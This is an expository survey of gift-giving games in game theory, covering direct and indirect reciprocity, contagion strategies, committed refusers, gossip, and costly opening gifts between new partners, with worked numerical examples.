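# Gift-giving games: how norms of reciprocity persist when players know little about each other's past

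## The gift-giving game and why giving needs an explanation

In game theory, a gift-giving game is an encounter in which one player can give up something to provide another with a larger benefit, and nothing in the encounter rewards the giver. Biologists and many economists call it the donation game and use it to study how people come to help one another when helping requires a sacrifice. A player who considers only the present encounter refuses to give, yet people give to colleagues, neighbours and strangers, and many groups keep up norms of giving for generations. In this literature, a norm is a rule that most players follow about whom to give to and how to treat those who give or refuse.

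Most explanations of giving rely on future rewards. Someone who gives today may receive more tomorrow, but only if the people they meet then know what they did and respond to it. Old friends remember what each did for the other, but strangers in an online market may see only a rating. In *Evolution and information in a gift-giving game*, Johnson, Levine and Pesendorfer (2001) let players consult information systems, which are rules that turn past behaviour into a record for later partners, and asked which norm of giving and which information system survive in the long run. Much other theory, both earlier and later, addresses parts of that question.

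### Two versions of the game

A gift costs the giver c and brings the recipient a benefit b, where b > c > 0. In the one-way version of the game, only one player has a choice. If that player gives, the giver's payoff is −c and the recipient's is b; otherwise both get 0. The running example uses b = 3 and c = 1. The overview of game families in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) treats the one-way version as the standard benchmark for research on reputation, because it leaves little to study except how an onlooker judges a single act.

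In the mutual version, which Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, use, both players decide at the same moment whether to give. A player's own payoff is then as follows:

| | Partner gives | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Player refuses | b = 3 | 0 |

Refusing earns a player exactly 1 more than giving, whether or not the partner gives. The partner alone decides whether the player receives a gift, so the player's own choice only determines whether they bear the cost of giving, c. Both players therefore refuse and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had given. This makes the mutual version a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, because the gain from refusing is always c. In the general prisoner's dilemma, that gain can be larger or smaller against a giver than against a refuser.

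The giver's choice is even starker in the one-way version, where giving yields −1 and refusing yields 0. Yet everyone would gain if everyone gave. A player who is the giver in one encounter and the recipient in the next gets a total of 2 if all players give and 0 if all refuse.

### Other meanings of "gift"

Recipients in the gift-giving game cannot return a favour within the encounter, unlike workers in the similarly named "gift-exchange game" that labour economists study. In that game, an employer offers a wage, and the worker sees it before deciding how hard to work. Experimenters use the game to find out whether people return favours when no future is at stake. Its background is George Akerlof's 1982 argument, mentioned in Reinstein's survey *The Economics of the Gift* (2014), that labour contracts can be understood as an exchange of gifts.

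Anthropologists studied gifts long before economists modelled them. Malinowski (1920), in *Kula; the Circulating Exchange of Valuables*, described how men passed shell necklaces in one direction and armshells in the other around a ring of islands off eastern New Guinea. The islanders prized these objects but rarely wore them. Each man exchanged only with lifelong partners. An old chief might have a hundred or more on each side, and a young commoner a few. A man who gave a fine pair of armshells expected a necklace of equal worth on a later visit, perhaps a year later. A partner who had none good enough gave a smaller one in the meantime as a token of good faith. The islanders distinguished this exchange from barter, for which they had a separate word. Nobody could strictly enforce the equivalence of gift and return gift. In Malinowski's account, the main sanction was the shame of being thought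 stingy, and whole districts had a bad reputation for being "slow" and "hard".

Hann and James recount in *Argonauts Revisited* that Marcel Mauss drew on this material almost at once to illustrate his theory of the gift. Gill and Thomas (2022), whose *The dynamic efficiency of gifting* is a useful guide to the economic side of that theory, stress that the gifts Mauss described were reciprocal, public and bound up with ritual. Game-theoretic models keep some of these features. The giver gives something up now and may receive a return later, which no court enforces and which depends on how the giver has behaved and who has heard about it. The models leave out the ritual, the differences of rank, and the personal histories that made the best Kula shells famous. They may apply to more than ordinary presents, since Reinstein finds it hard to distinguish a gift economy from repeated commercial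 dealings that rest on reputation.

The models also assume that b exceeds c, which is not obviously true of actual presents. In a 1993 survey of students, the economist Joel Waldfogel found that recipients valued their presents at roughly 16% less than the givers had paid. Solnick and Hemenway, with a broader sample, found that the median gift added 11% in value. If Waldfogel is right, many holiday presents destroy value and so are not moves in a gift-giving game. Gill and Thomas, who review the dispute, reply that the waste can have a purpose, since a visible sacrifice is evidence that the giver is a trustworthy partner. In *Gift Giving and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Carmichael and MacLeod (1997) worked out a similar idea for gifts between new partners.

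### Two partners who meet again

Suppose the same two players play the mutual version repeatedly. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on the next round relative to the present one. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Each player gives as long as neither has ever refused, and never gives again after any refusal.

A player who keeps to the rule receives b − c in every round. Added up with the proper weights, that is worth

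(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

A player who refuses gets b in this round, because the partner is still giving, and 0 in every round after it. Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

Multiplying out gives b − c ≥ b − δb, and hence δ ≥ c/b.

In the running example, the threshold for δ is one third. At δ = 0.9, continued giving is worth 20 and refusing is worth 3, so the player gives. At δ = 0.2, giving is worth only 2.5, so the player refuses. The requirement is mild. If δ is the chance of another round, a partnership at the threshold lasts only one and a half rounds on average. The same threshold follows from a general condition in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the economic theory. It states that the gain from cheating today must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times what the cheater then loses per round. Here the gain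 is c and the loss per round is b − c.

The threat also has to be believable. It is, because once somebody has refused, each player expects the other to refuse for good. A gift would then lower the giver's payoff by 1 and bring nothing back, so carrying out the punishment is in the punisher's own interest.

In the one-way version, the threshold depends on how the giver is chosen. If the two partners alternate, the giver gives up c now and receives b in the next round, so the condition is again δ ≥ c/b. If a coin toss picks the giver each round, a player may have to give several times before receiving anything. Each future round is then worth only (b − c)/2 to each player on average, and the threshold rises to 2c/(b + c), which is one half in the example.

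### Equilibrium, and why there are too many

Two partners who follow the punishing rule are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) notes that in a single encounter of the mutual version, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to refuse. An equilibrium is strict if a player who deviates alone does worse. Mutual refusal in a single encounter is strict because a lone giver loses 1.

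In the repeated game, whether an equilibrium is strict can depend on whether single acts or whole strategies are compared. When the punishing partners have δ above one third, any single act that departs from their rule lowers the payoff of the player who commits it, both while the giving lasts and after it has broken down. The equilibrium is therefore strict act by act. But it is not strict for whole strategies, because a player who switched from the rule to unconditional giving would lose nothing, since the partner never refuses and there is never an occasion to punish. This difference turns out to matter a great deal.

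Permanent refusal is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, whatever the value of δ, and so are countless patterns between refusal and constant giving if players are patient enough. Under the folk theorem, if players are patient enough and see everything that happens, any division of payoffs that the game can produce is the outcome of some equilibrium, provided it leaves each player better off than the worst the others can impose. James Friedman published an early version of the theorem in 1971, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published a general one in 1986. In the running example, the worst is 0, so one partner could give in every round and the other only in every second round, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. The threat of permanent refusal can sustain this arrangement because both partners do better than they would under refusal. The partner who gives less could cut back further,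 to barely more than one round in three.

The folk theorem thus shows that giving is possible among self-interested players, but it gives no reason to expect it. There are many equilibria, and something has to lead all the players to expect the same one. Wolitzky cites this difficulty, which Bowles and Gintis call the "missing choreographer" problem. He also points out that how patient players must be for such threats to work does not depend on the size of the group, as long as everyone observes everything. He considers that assumption extreme because hardly anyone in a large society observes everything.

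### Letting strategies compete

The evolutionary approach uses history to explain how players come to coordinate on an equilibrium, so they need not reason their way to it. Strategies that do well become more common, either because those who use them leave more offspring or because others copy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) stresses that "evolution" here may simply mean change in beliefs and norms over time.

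In a large population that plays the single-encounter mutual game in random pairs, a giver earns 3x − 1 on average and a refuser earns 3x, where x is the share of givers. When nine in ten players give, givers earn 1.7 and refusers 2.7; when one in ten gives, givers earn −0.7 and refusers 0.3. Refusers always earn 1 more than givers, so refusing spreads until nobody gives. The average payoff falls from 2 when everyone gives to 0 when nobody does, even though each player who switches to refusing earns more than they would by giving.

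A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few players using another strategy cannot displace it. John Maynard Smith's definition requires that an invader earn less against residents than residents earn against each other. If the two earn the same, residents must earn more against the invader than the invader earns against its own kind. Unconditional refusal is stable in the single encounter because an invading giver earns −1 against residents, who earn 0 against each other. The punishing rule in the repeated game is not stable, because unconditional givers who enter a population of punishers earn the same as the punishers in both comparisons. Their share can grow by chance, and once punishers are scarce, refusers can exploit the many unconditional givers.

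Tkadlec and colleagues followed this cycle in simulations of endlessly repeated play. Players compare payoffs with a randomly chosen player and tend to copy whoever does better. Occasionally a player switches to a random strategy, which is called a mutation. In a reduced version with three strategies, the population moved from always refusing to "generous tit-for-tat" (give after a gift, and sometimes after a refusal too), drifted towards always giving, and then fell back to always refusing. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) argue in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that, because giving comes and goes in this way, the amount observed depends on how long each phase lasts.

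The length of the phases depends on the mutation rate and population size, neither of which plays a part in the folk theorem. Among players who react only to the partner's last move, Tkadlec and colleagues found no substantial giving when mutations were extremely rare and the cost c exceeded half the benefit b, although the folk theorem allows giving whenever b exceeds c. With a mutation rate of one in a hundred, substantial giving appeared even at these higher costs. Mutation keeps supplying refusers, whose presence gives reciprocators a small advantage over unconditional givers and so stops the drift. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, reports that gift-giving games mostly stayed at low payoffs with 100 players and rare mutation, while with 1,000 players and a mutation rate of one in a hundred the population reached the maximum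 payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tried. This largely answers the pessimism of earlier simulations, though the mutants in his model come disproportionately from near-deterministic strategies, and the model doesn't show how real people find new strategies.

When a game has several stable states, stochastic stability selects those in which a population that learns and occasionally errs spends almost all its time as errors become very rare. Johnson, Levine and Pesendorfer used this criterion and found that gift-giving survives if the recipient gains more than four times what the giver loses, and disappears if the gain is less than twice the loss.

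### What players know about each other

The calculations for repeated play all concern two partners who meet again and remember. This is direct reciprocity, where I give to you because you gave to me. Under indirect reciprocity, I give to you because of how you treated others. In the simplest case, A sees B help C, and A later helps B. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two by the source of the information. People use their own experience of a person in direct reciprocity and also consider other people's experience in indirect reciprocity.

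A norm of indirect reciprocity therefore needs two parts, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) distinguishes as an action rule and an assessment rule. The action rule prescribes whom to help, given people's reputations, such as "give to those in good standing." The assessment rule prescribes how a person's reputation changes after an act. For example, it determines whether someone who refuses to give to a person in bad standing loses their own good standing.

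How well this works depends on what players can find out, and the theory distinguishes three situations. In the one with the least information, players know only what they have experienced themselves. In the usual model, as Wolitzky describes it, members of a population are paired at random in each period, and each sees only what their current partner does. Someone who refused to give yesterday will probably meet a person today who doesn't know about it.

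In the opposite case, players have a shared record, so they all see the same entry or verdict about a given person, as buyers on a trading site see the same rating of a seller. Players then agree on who has a bad record, though they may disagree about what to do about it.

In the case between these two, people observe or hear about others and form private opinions of them. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* traces disagreement to two sources: two people may watch different encounters, or one may misread an encounter that both watched. One disagreement can lead to another, because two onlookers who differ over whether a recipient deserved help may also differ over the person who gave it. Economists use the term "private monitoring" for every case in which players do not all receive the same information, including both private opinions and bare personal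 experience.

Missing information and false information are different problems, and either can occur whether or not people share a record. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, study missing information. In their model, the person deciding whether to give may not know the recipient's reputation, and neither may the onlookers who will judge the decision. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability* studies false information, using a model in which everyone holds the same view of a person at any moment, but that view is sometimes wrong.

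Gaps in what players know about the past make refusing safer, as a calculation with b = 3 and c = 1 shows. Suppose a player who refuses to give loses all future exchange of gifts, but only if the refusal comes to light, which happens half the time. The expected loss is then halved, and the threshold for δ in the mutual version rises from one third to one half. Errors make giving less worthwhile because they lead to the punishment of people who gave. If one round in a hundred produces a false report of a refusal, a rule of permanent punishment ends a faultless partnership after a hundred rounds on average. More reporting reduces the gaps but also creates more chances for error.

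## Giving among strangers who know only their own experience

A group can keep up giving even if its members know only what happened in their own encounters. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows this with an example in which players keep changing partners. In the harshest version of the model, players are anonymous, so a player who meets someone unwilling to give can neither warn others nor recognise that person later. The player can respond only by treating everybody worse, and under some conditions the prospect of this is enough to keep people giving.

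### How one refusal spreads

Suppose N players meet in random pairs each round, play the mutual version of the game, and see only what their current partner does. Under a contagion strategy, a player gives until a partner refuses to give to them, and from then on refuses everyone. A player who breaks the rule by refusing first also keeps refusing.

Four players are enough to show how this works. In round 1 Ann refuses Ben, while Carl and Dora give to each other. In round 2 Ann and Ben both refuse. With a probability of one third they meet each other, in which case Carl and Dora notice nothing and round 3 begins just as round 2 did. Otherwise Ann meets one of the two remaining givers and Ben meets the other, and from then on nobody gives. Ann therefore receives a gift in round 1 and exactly one more, in the first later round in which she meets Carl or Dora. With b = 3 and c = 1, refusing is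 worth

3 + 6δ/(3 − δ)

to her, and giving throughout is worth 2/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 the two values are 5.6 and 20, so she gives. The threshold for δ is about 0.54, compared with one third for two fixed partners. Ben never punishes Ann in particular. He refuses whoever he meets, and Ann suffers because the group runs out of givers.

Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, worked out the process for groups of any size. The number of refusers never falls, and it can at most double each round. In a large population it nearly doubles at first, because the few refusers hardly ever meet each other. The time a refusal takes to reach everyone therefore grows only with the logarithm of N. In the running example, the threshold for δ is about 0.89 with a thousand players and about 0.945 with a million, so multiplying the population by a thousand halves the permissible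 impatience, 1 − δ.

According to Wolitzky, contagion strategies form a Nash equilibrium whenever (1 − δ) log N tends to zero, that is, when a refusal spreads quickly compared with how far ahead players look. But for any fixed δ, they stop being an equilibrium once N is large enough. At δ = 0.9, fear of contagion deters a first refusal among a thousand players but not among a million.

Refusals spread more slowly in the one-way version, because only half the players have a choice in any round and a refuser cannot spread refusal while in the role of recipient. With four players and a coin toss for the roles, the threshold in the running example is about 0.69, compared with one half for two fixed partners. Camera and Gioffré (2022) proved in *Cooperation in indefinitely repeated helping games* that for every group size and every ratio of cost to benefit, there is a range of δ in which contagion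 sustains giving. The range can have an upper limit as well as a lower one, because very patient players may be unwilling to punish.

### Why a punisher might hold back

After Ann's refusal, the rule tells Ben to refuse his next partner. Refusing saves him 1, but it may turn a giver into a refuser whom he will meet again. With four players, he is still better off following the rule. If he gives in round 2, he loses 1 and has a two-thirds chance of preserving one giver for round 3. He would meet that giver with a probability of one third and receive 3, so his expected return is at most two thirds.

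In a large population of very patient players, however, Ben would rather keep giving for a while. There will be four refusers in round 3 if he refuses and three if he gives. The number of refusers roughly doubles each round, so having three instead of four delays the spread of refusal by about 0.4 of a round. Ben can expect this delay to bring him extra gifts worth about 1.2, which is more than his gift costs. If people in his position keep giving, Ann has less to fear.

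This problem does not rule out a Nash equilibrium, because no first refusal occurs while everyone follows the rule. A sequential equilibrium also requires each player's choice to be the best one after every possible history, including histories that begin with somebody's slip. Kandori's plain contagion strategies meet this requirement only for some payoffs and discount factors. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, modified them so that they always meet it when players are sufficiently patient.

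Ellison solved this problem by making the punishment milder, until a player who has seen only gifts is exactly indifferent between giving and starting a wave of refusals. Slowing the spread becomes less worthwhile as more people refuse, so a player who has already met a refusal, and therefore knows that others are refusing too, strictly prefers to refuse. Ellison described two ways to soften the punishment. In one, everybody sees a random public signal that occasionally tells the whole population to start giving again. In the other, a refusal affects only later rounds at fixed intervals, so a refusal in round 3 might affect only rounds 13, 23, 33 and so on, while giving continues in between. Wolitzky calls the realism of such strategies debatable.

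Milder punishment also makes the norm less fragile. Kandori had worried that a little noise would cause "complete breakdown of cooperation in the community", since under the plain strategy one mistake ends all giving. Under Ellison's version each breakdown lasts a limited time on average, so players give in almost every round if they are very patient and mistakes are rare enough. This result holds for a fixed population as the error rate shrinks. It no longer applies if the population grows while the error rate per person stays the same, because the number of mistakes per round keeps rising.

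Deb, González Díaz and Renault (2013) showed in *Uniform Folk Theorems in Repeated Anonymous Random Matching Games* that players can recover from mistakes with simpler rules. Players divide time into ever longer blocks, punish until the current block ends, and then all start afresh. These rules are only approximately optimal, because a player could gain slightly by refusing near the end of a block, when little punishment remains.

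Contagion in the gift-giving game depends on the fact that punishing immediately saves the punisher money. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, studied a game between buyers and sellers that lacks this feature. A seller chooses high or low effort, and a buyer who cannot see the effort chooses an expensive or a cheap product. The expensive one is the better choice only if effort is high. A buyer cheated in the first round has good reason to think that only one seller cheated and that the next will probably be honest. She should therefore buy the expensive product again, so the threat of contagion is not credible. The remedy is an opening phase during which cheated buyers do not react. By the time it ends, a cheated buyer believes that the seller has been cheating since the first round and has cheated nearly every buyer. She expects most other buyers to start punishing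 too, so she is willing to do the same.

Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2020 that the folk theorem holds in this setting too, so fully rational players can sustain nearly every division of payoffs that anonymity permits. For instance, one named player might take gifts for a long stretch without giving, while all the others give. If somebody else refuses too, the others can detect statistically that two players are refusing instead of one. Wolitzky suggests that such results may seem "too good to be true".

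### A few people who never give

Ellison's repair deals with people who slip occasionally, but he noted that a single "crazy" player who always refuses would defeat contagion strategies, and that a large population probably contains one. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved an impossibility theorem based on this remark. They assume that each player independently has a small fixed probability ε of being committed to never giving. If the population is large and anonymous, rational players then hardly ever give in any equilibrium, however patient they are. The argument has five steps.

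1. In an anonymous population nobody can single out a partner for better or worse treatment, so committed refusers receive about as many gifts as anyone else.
2. Suppose a rational player imitates a committed refuser from the start. If there are n real ones, the rest of the population sees exactly what it would have seen with n + 1 real ones and no imitator.
3. In a large population, n and n + 1 are almost equally likely. With 10,000 players and ε = 1%, the probability of exactly 100 committed refusers is 4.01%, and that of exactly 101 is 3.97%.
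4. The imitator therefore shifts the odds of what the population sees only slightly. Whatever rule the others follow, the imitator's expected loss of gifts is small.
5. The imitator saves c on every gift that a rational player would have made. In equilibrium this saving cannot exceed the loss from step 4, so rational players can make very few gifts.

The theorem covers all strategies, however forgiving. Under a tolerant norm, giving might break down only after more than a hundred people had refused, but then one person's refusal would seldom cause the breakdown, so each person could safely refuse.

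An earlier version of the work, Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), quantifies the effect with a bound. In the running example, rational players' average payoff is at most 3Δ times what universal giving would bring, where Δ measures how far one additional refuser shifts the probability distribution of the number of refusers. With 10,000 players and ε = 1%, Δ is about 0.04, so rational players get at most 12% of the full payoff. With a million players, they get at most 1.2%. The discount factor does not appear in the bound.

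The argument depends on uncertainty about the number of refusers. If everyone knew that the number was even, one imitator would make it odd, which could reveal the deviation, and the argument would fail. The argument is also weak when refusers are very few. With one committed refuser on average, however large the population, Δ is about 0.37 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing in the running example. But these exceptions are narrow, since in a large society nobody knows exactly how many people will never give.

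The same working paper suggests that people might respond by keeping to small groups. A larger group offers more gains from exchange but is more likely to include someone who never gives. Under simple assumptions, the best size for an anonymous group is on the order of 1/ε, or around a hundred people if one person in a hundred never gives. Even perfectly patient people would then have a reason not to deal with everybody.

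### Partners who recognise each other but seldom meet

If players can recognise past partners, as most people can, committed refusers need not destroy giving, because each pair can treat its dealings separately and a refusal can end giving only within that pair. This requires pairs to meet often. Among a thousand players in the running example, a given pair meets once in 999 rounds on average, and the threshold for δ is about 0.998 even before allowing for the chance that the partner is a committed refuser. Contagion among rational players needed a δ of only 0.89.

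In general, separate relationships sustain giving when (1 − δ)N is small. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, examined the case where (1 − δ)N is large, so that players interact constantly but seldom meet the same person twice within the period they care about. Giving again disappears if each player may be a committed refuser and players learn about others only from how their partners treat them.

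Punishing everybody does not work here, for the same reason as under anonymity, so punishment must fall on particular people. Since the injured partner won't meet the refuser again soon, third parties have to carry it out, and they must know who among the N players has refused. But in each round a player learns only one bit of information about other people's behaviour, namely whether the current partner gave or refused.

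One bit of information per round is too little to sustain giving when the population is large relative to players' patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if N people's types are independent, k bits can reflect each person's type only to an extent of the order of √(k/N) on average. In a majority vote, for example, the outcome is a single bit, and each of N voters decides it with a probability of about 1/√N. For what a player has seen to depend appreciably on the behaviour of each of the others, k must be of the same order as N. At one bit per round, a refusal therefore takes about N rounds to have consequences, and when (1 − δ)N is large, players care little about anything that far away.

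Giving would still disappear as the population grows even if players could also see the latest act of, say, ten randomly chosen people in every round. The theorem does not cover information about the person a player is about to meet, such as the labels in Kandori's second result. That kind of information can sustain giving even in an infinite population.

### What gossip adds

News can travel too slowly to sustain giving, but ordinary conversation removes this obstacle. Sugaya and Wolitzky let partners talk before deciding whether to give, though the talk is free and unverifiable. In their simpler construction, each player keeps a blacklist of people believed to have refused a rational player. When partners meet, they exchange blacklists and add any missing names. Each then gives unless the other is on the list.

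In a single conversation, people can now pass on a verdict on every member of the population, which is N bits instead of one. When someone refuses to give to a rational player, the number of lists naming the refuser roughly doubles each round, and within a time of order log N almost everybody refuses to give to that person. Giving among rational players is therefore possible when (1 − δ) log N is small. Contagion required the same condition when everyone was rational, but now innocent people no longer suffer. This condition is also close to the best that pairwise meetings allow, because even if everyone passes on everything, at most 2^t people can have heard of an act after t rounds. People can talk to different partners from those they exchange gifts with, as long as they talk often enough for news to spread quickly.

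With blacklists, players are willing to tell the truth because they gain nothing by lying. A player's list affects only how others treat the people on it, and nobody reports on themselves. Being indifferent between honesty and lying is a weak reason to be honest, since anyone with a grudge or a rival would have a reason to lie. The model also assumes that committed refusers talk as the equilibrium prescribes. Their talk cannot improve how others treat them, but a refuser who listed innocent people would cut those people off from gifts. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that their constructions do not withstand everything committed refusers might say, and they leave malicious reporting as an open problem.

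Blacklists are also only approximately optimal. Very rarely, a player may discover that nearly everybody is a committed refuser. The few remaining givers will then hardly ever meet again, so the player should stop giving even to people who are not on the list. A second construction handles this case exactly, but its strategies are much more complicated. Players first talk to establish whether there are enough rational people, and give only if there are.

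In this version, each report includes the names of everyone who passed it on, as in "Alice told me that Bob told her that Carol refused David". A listener relies on news about Carol only if she was not one of the people who passed it on. Because every act has two witnesses, the giver and the recipient, no single liar can distort what the others conclude, though several liars acting together could. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not offer these strategies to describe how people behave, and the blacklists are much more like real gossip.

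People often have a stake in what they say about others, and the need for honest reports then limits what a community can achieve. Someone who has been refused a gift and now intends to refuse everyone has no reason to report the refusal, since doing so would leave fewer givers to exploit. Wolitzky's survey cites several models in which people report cheats truthfully if the punishment is temporary but not if it is permanent. Ali and Miller (2021), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, found that it also matters who is tempted to cheat. If both sides of a trade are tempted, as in the mutual version of the gift-giving game, traders report cheats truthfully only when the volume of trade is low. If only one side is tempted, the need for honest reports does not limit trade.

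## Gifts that open a relationship between strangers

Strangers who hear no gossip can keep giving if they are free to stay with a partner who treats them well. In models of voluntary separation, two partners play the mutual version of the game, see only what happens between them, and then decide whether to play together again. If either leaves, both return to a pool and immediately find new partners. Wolitzky mentions employment, business and romance as natural examples. Partners who stay together can reward each other with future gifts, but a cheat can escape punishment by leaving.

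### Why strangers cannot start by giving

Suppose the population is so large that nobody meets a former partner again, and that players can't tell a newcomer from someone who has abandoned a partner. Each player survives to the next round with probability γ, which replaces the discount factor. For simplicity, partners die at the same time.

At γ = 0.9, a player lives for ten rounds on average. If everyone gave from the first meeting and stayed with any partner who gave, an honest player in the running example (b = 3, c = 1) could expect 2 per round, or 20 in all. A player who never gave and changed partners after every round could expect 3 per round, or 30 in all. The victims can only leave, which doesn't hurt the cheat because the next partner is just as generous. More patience doesn't help, since a longer life raises both totals in the same proportion. In *Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's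 Dilemma*, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2005) prove that a population cannot be in equilibrium if all its members follow the same rule and that rule is to give at the first meeting.

The threat of a break-up deters cheating only if starting again is worse than carrying on. Wolitzky traces this idea to Shapiro and Stiglitz's 1984 model of employment, in which firms pay workers enough to make them fear dismissal.

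### A trial period

A slow start makes new relationships less attractive. Under a trust-building strategy, new partners give each other nothing for T rounds but stay together. They then give in every round, and any departure from the rule ends the relationship. Newcomers to online markets may go through a similar period in which they accept poor terms.

To find how long the trial must be, measure payoffs in units of b − c, so that mutual giving brings 1 per round. A cheat gets b/(b − c) in the round of the betrayal. Writing this as 1 + g gives g = c/(b − c), which is one half in the running example. Cheating does not pay if

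γ^(T+1) ≤ γ − (1 − γ)g.

The condition comes from comparing average payoffs per round over a lifetime. Staying in an established relationship is worth 1. A cheat gets 1 + g for one round, which has weight 1 − γ, and then makes a fresh start. This is worth γ^(T+1), because the cheat must survive to the next round and then through T rounds without gifts. Cheating is unprofitable if 1 ≥ (1 − γ)(1 + g) + γ^(T+1), which rearranges to the condition above.

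With no trial period, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.85, so the condition fails. One trial round lowers the left side to 0.81, so the condition holds. In the original payoffs, staying is worth 20, while cheating is worth 3 plus the value of a fresh start, which totals 21 without a trial round and 19.2 with one.

A newcomer can therefore expect a payoff of 18, or 0.9 of what full cooperation would bring. In general the share is γ^T. Wolitzky's survey has γ^(T+1), which would be 0.81 here, but its payoff formula gives γ^T. If a gift lowered the giver's payoff by 2 instead of 1, g would be 2, newcomers would need three trial rounds, and the share would fall to 0.73. For very long-lived players, the trial takes roughly g rounds, a negligible part of their lives.

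Trust-building can also start in a population where no one gives. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that a population in which everyone refuses to give and then leaves is in equilibrium, but a few players who refuse once, stay and then give can invade it. These players do as well as the residents when matched with residents, and better when matched with each other.

A norm for new partners can be both efficient and discriminatory. Wolitzky cites a 2006 model by Jan Eeckhout in which partners use an irrelevant visible trait, such as skin colour, to decide when to start cooperating. This can make everybody better off than a uniform trial period would.

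### A gift in place of the delay

Carmichael and MacLeod showed that a gift at the start of a relationship can replace the delay. New partners exchange gifts and then cooperate immediately. Unlike gifts in the rest of the game, these opening gifts must cost the giver more than they are worth to the recipient. Corbett sets out and simulates the model in a master's essay, *Gift Giving Between Computational Agents in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2008).

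Since both partners give an opening gift of the same size, each loses k, the price of the gift minus its value to the recipient. An honest player loses k once per relationship, while a cheat loses it again with every new partner. In the running example, staying in an established relationship is worth 20. Cheating brings 3 now and, with probability 0.9, a new relationship worth 20 − k, for an expected total of 21 − 0.9k. Cheating is therefore no better than staying if k is at least 1.11.

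In general, k must exceed c/γ. It must also be less than (b − c)/(1 − γ), which is 20 here, or the opening gift would use up everything the relationship brings. A suitable gift exists whenever γ exceeds c/b, the same threshold as for two partners who cannot leave each other. Players who are free to leave must therefore give up more to cooperate, but they do not have to be more patient.

A trial period works in the same way, since it must also reduce a newcomer's payoff by at least c/γ. But a trial lasts a whole number of rounds, and one round without gifts reduces the payoff by 2, leaving the newcomer with 18. An opening gift with a net loss just above 1.11 leaves the newcomer with almost 18.9.

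Partners can waste time instead of money. Bergstrom, Kerr and Lachmann (2006), in *Building trust by wasting time*, studied a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then cooperate for a payoff of 2 or exploit the first player for 3. With these payoffs, cooperation lasts only if finding a new partner takes more than half as long as a round of play. If the search is shorter, a long courtship can make up the difference. Bergstrom and colleagues describe courtship as a punishment in advance, because the waste it requires equals the fine that would deter exploitation.

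### Why the gift should be of little use

Carmichael and MacLeod predicted that gift goods may have little use value even to people who own few of them. One reason is that receiving a useful gift offsets part of the cost of giving one. If partners exchanged gifts worth exactly what they cost, a cheat would recover the price of each gift and could keep changing partners at no net cost.

Useful gifts also attract people who come only to collect them. Suppose each player opens with a gift that costs 3.2 and is worth 2 to the recipient. The net cost of 1.2 is enough to deter cheating, and an honest player can expect 18.8. But someone who brings no gift, takes the partner's and moves on to a new partner gets 2 every round, or 20 in all. A gift that costs 1.2 and is worth nothing to the recipient deters cheating equally well and gives collectors nothing.

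Collectors are a particular problem when only one side gives. *Costly but worthless gifts facilitate courtship* (Sozou and Seymour, 2005) models a man who offers a gift to a woman who doesn't know whether he will stay. An expensive gift is evidence that he will, but she may be a collector who takes it and leaves. In the model, the gifts that work best are costly to him and worthless to her. *Good date gift* (2005), a news report on the study, gives dinner and show tickets as examples.

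A gift that the recipient can pass on also fails, because a cheat can buy one present and then give each new victim the one received from the last. When Corbett added such recyclers to her simulation, they took over most of the population. She suggests this may be why people give flowers and chocolates, which do not keep, and remove price tags, which makes presents harder to return.

### Who can displace the custom

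Carmichael and MacLeod proved that the custom of exchanging initial gifts is neutrally stable, meaning that a small group using another strategy does no better than those who follow it. Serial cheats spend too much on initial gifts, and people who bring none get no cooperation. In Corbett's simulations of 100 players, nobody cooperated when there were no initial gifts. With gifts of a suitable size, cooperation spread through the population even when only one player in ten followed the custom at the start. The simulations were small and each generation lasted only ten rounds, but they suggest that the custom doesn't need an initial majority to spread.

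Neutral stability does not rule out the kind of drift that undermines the punishing rule between fixed partners. Here, players who cooperate without insisting on an opening gift can spread by chance.

Each new pair also has a reason to skip the opening gift, even though the custom protects everybody. A cheat fears having to give another gift to the next partner, since the last one is already gone. Two new partners who trust each other to follow the rule can therefore skip the gift safely, as long as everyone else still insists on it. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that each individual has a selfish reason to demand the full courtship, because skipping it would invite exploitation. That seems doubtful, because by the time a partner could exploit anyone, the courtship is over and only the prospect of the next one matters.

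Corbett reports that Carmichael and MacLeod suspected that people who agreed on a smaller gift could invade a population that gave larger ones. She tested this with players who gave 13 to most partners but only 10 to each other. They earned about 28 on average, compared with about 21 for players who always gave 13. But under Carmichael and MacLeod's condition, gifts in her game had to exceed 12 to deter cheating, so they would have been too small if everybody had switched to 10.

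Signals that waste less have the same limit. A cheat can make a promise, for example, as easily as an honest person can. When Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara let new partners talk before playing, the partners avoided unnecessary waste by settling on the shortest trial period that still deterred cheating, but they could not do without one.

### Gifts as signals of commitment

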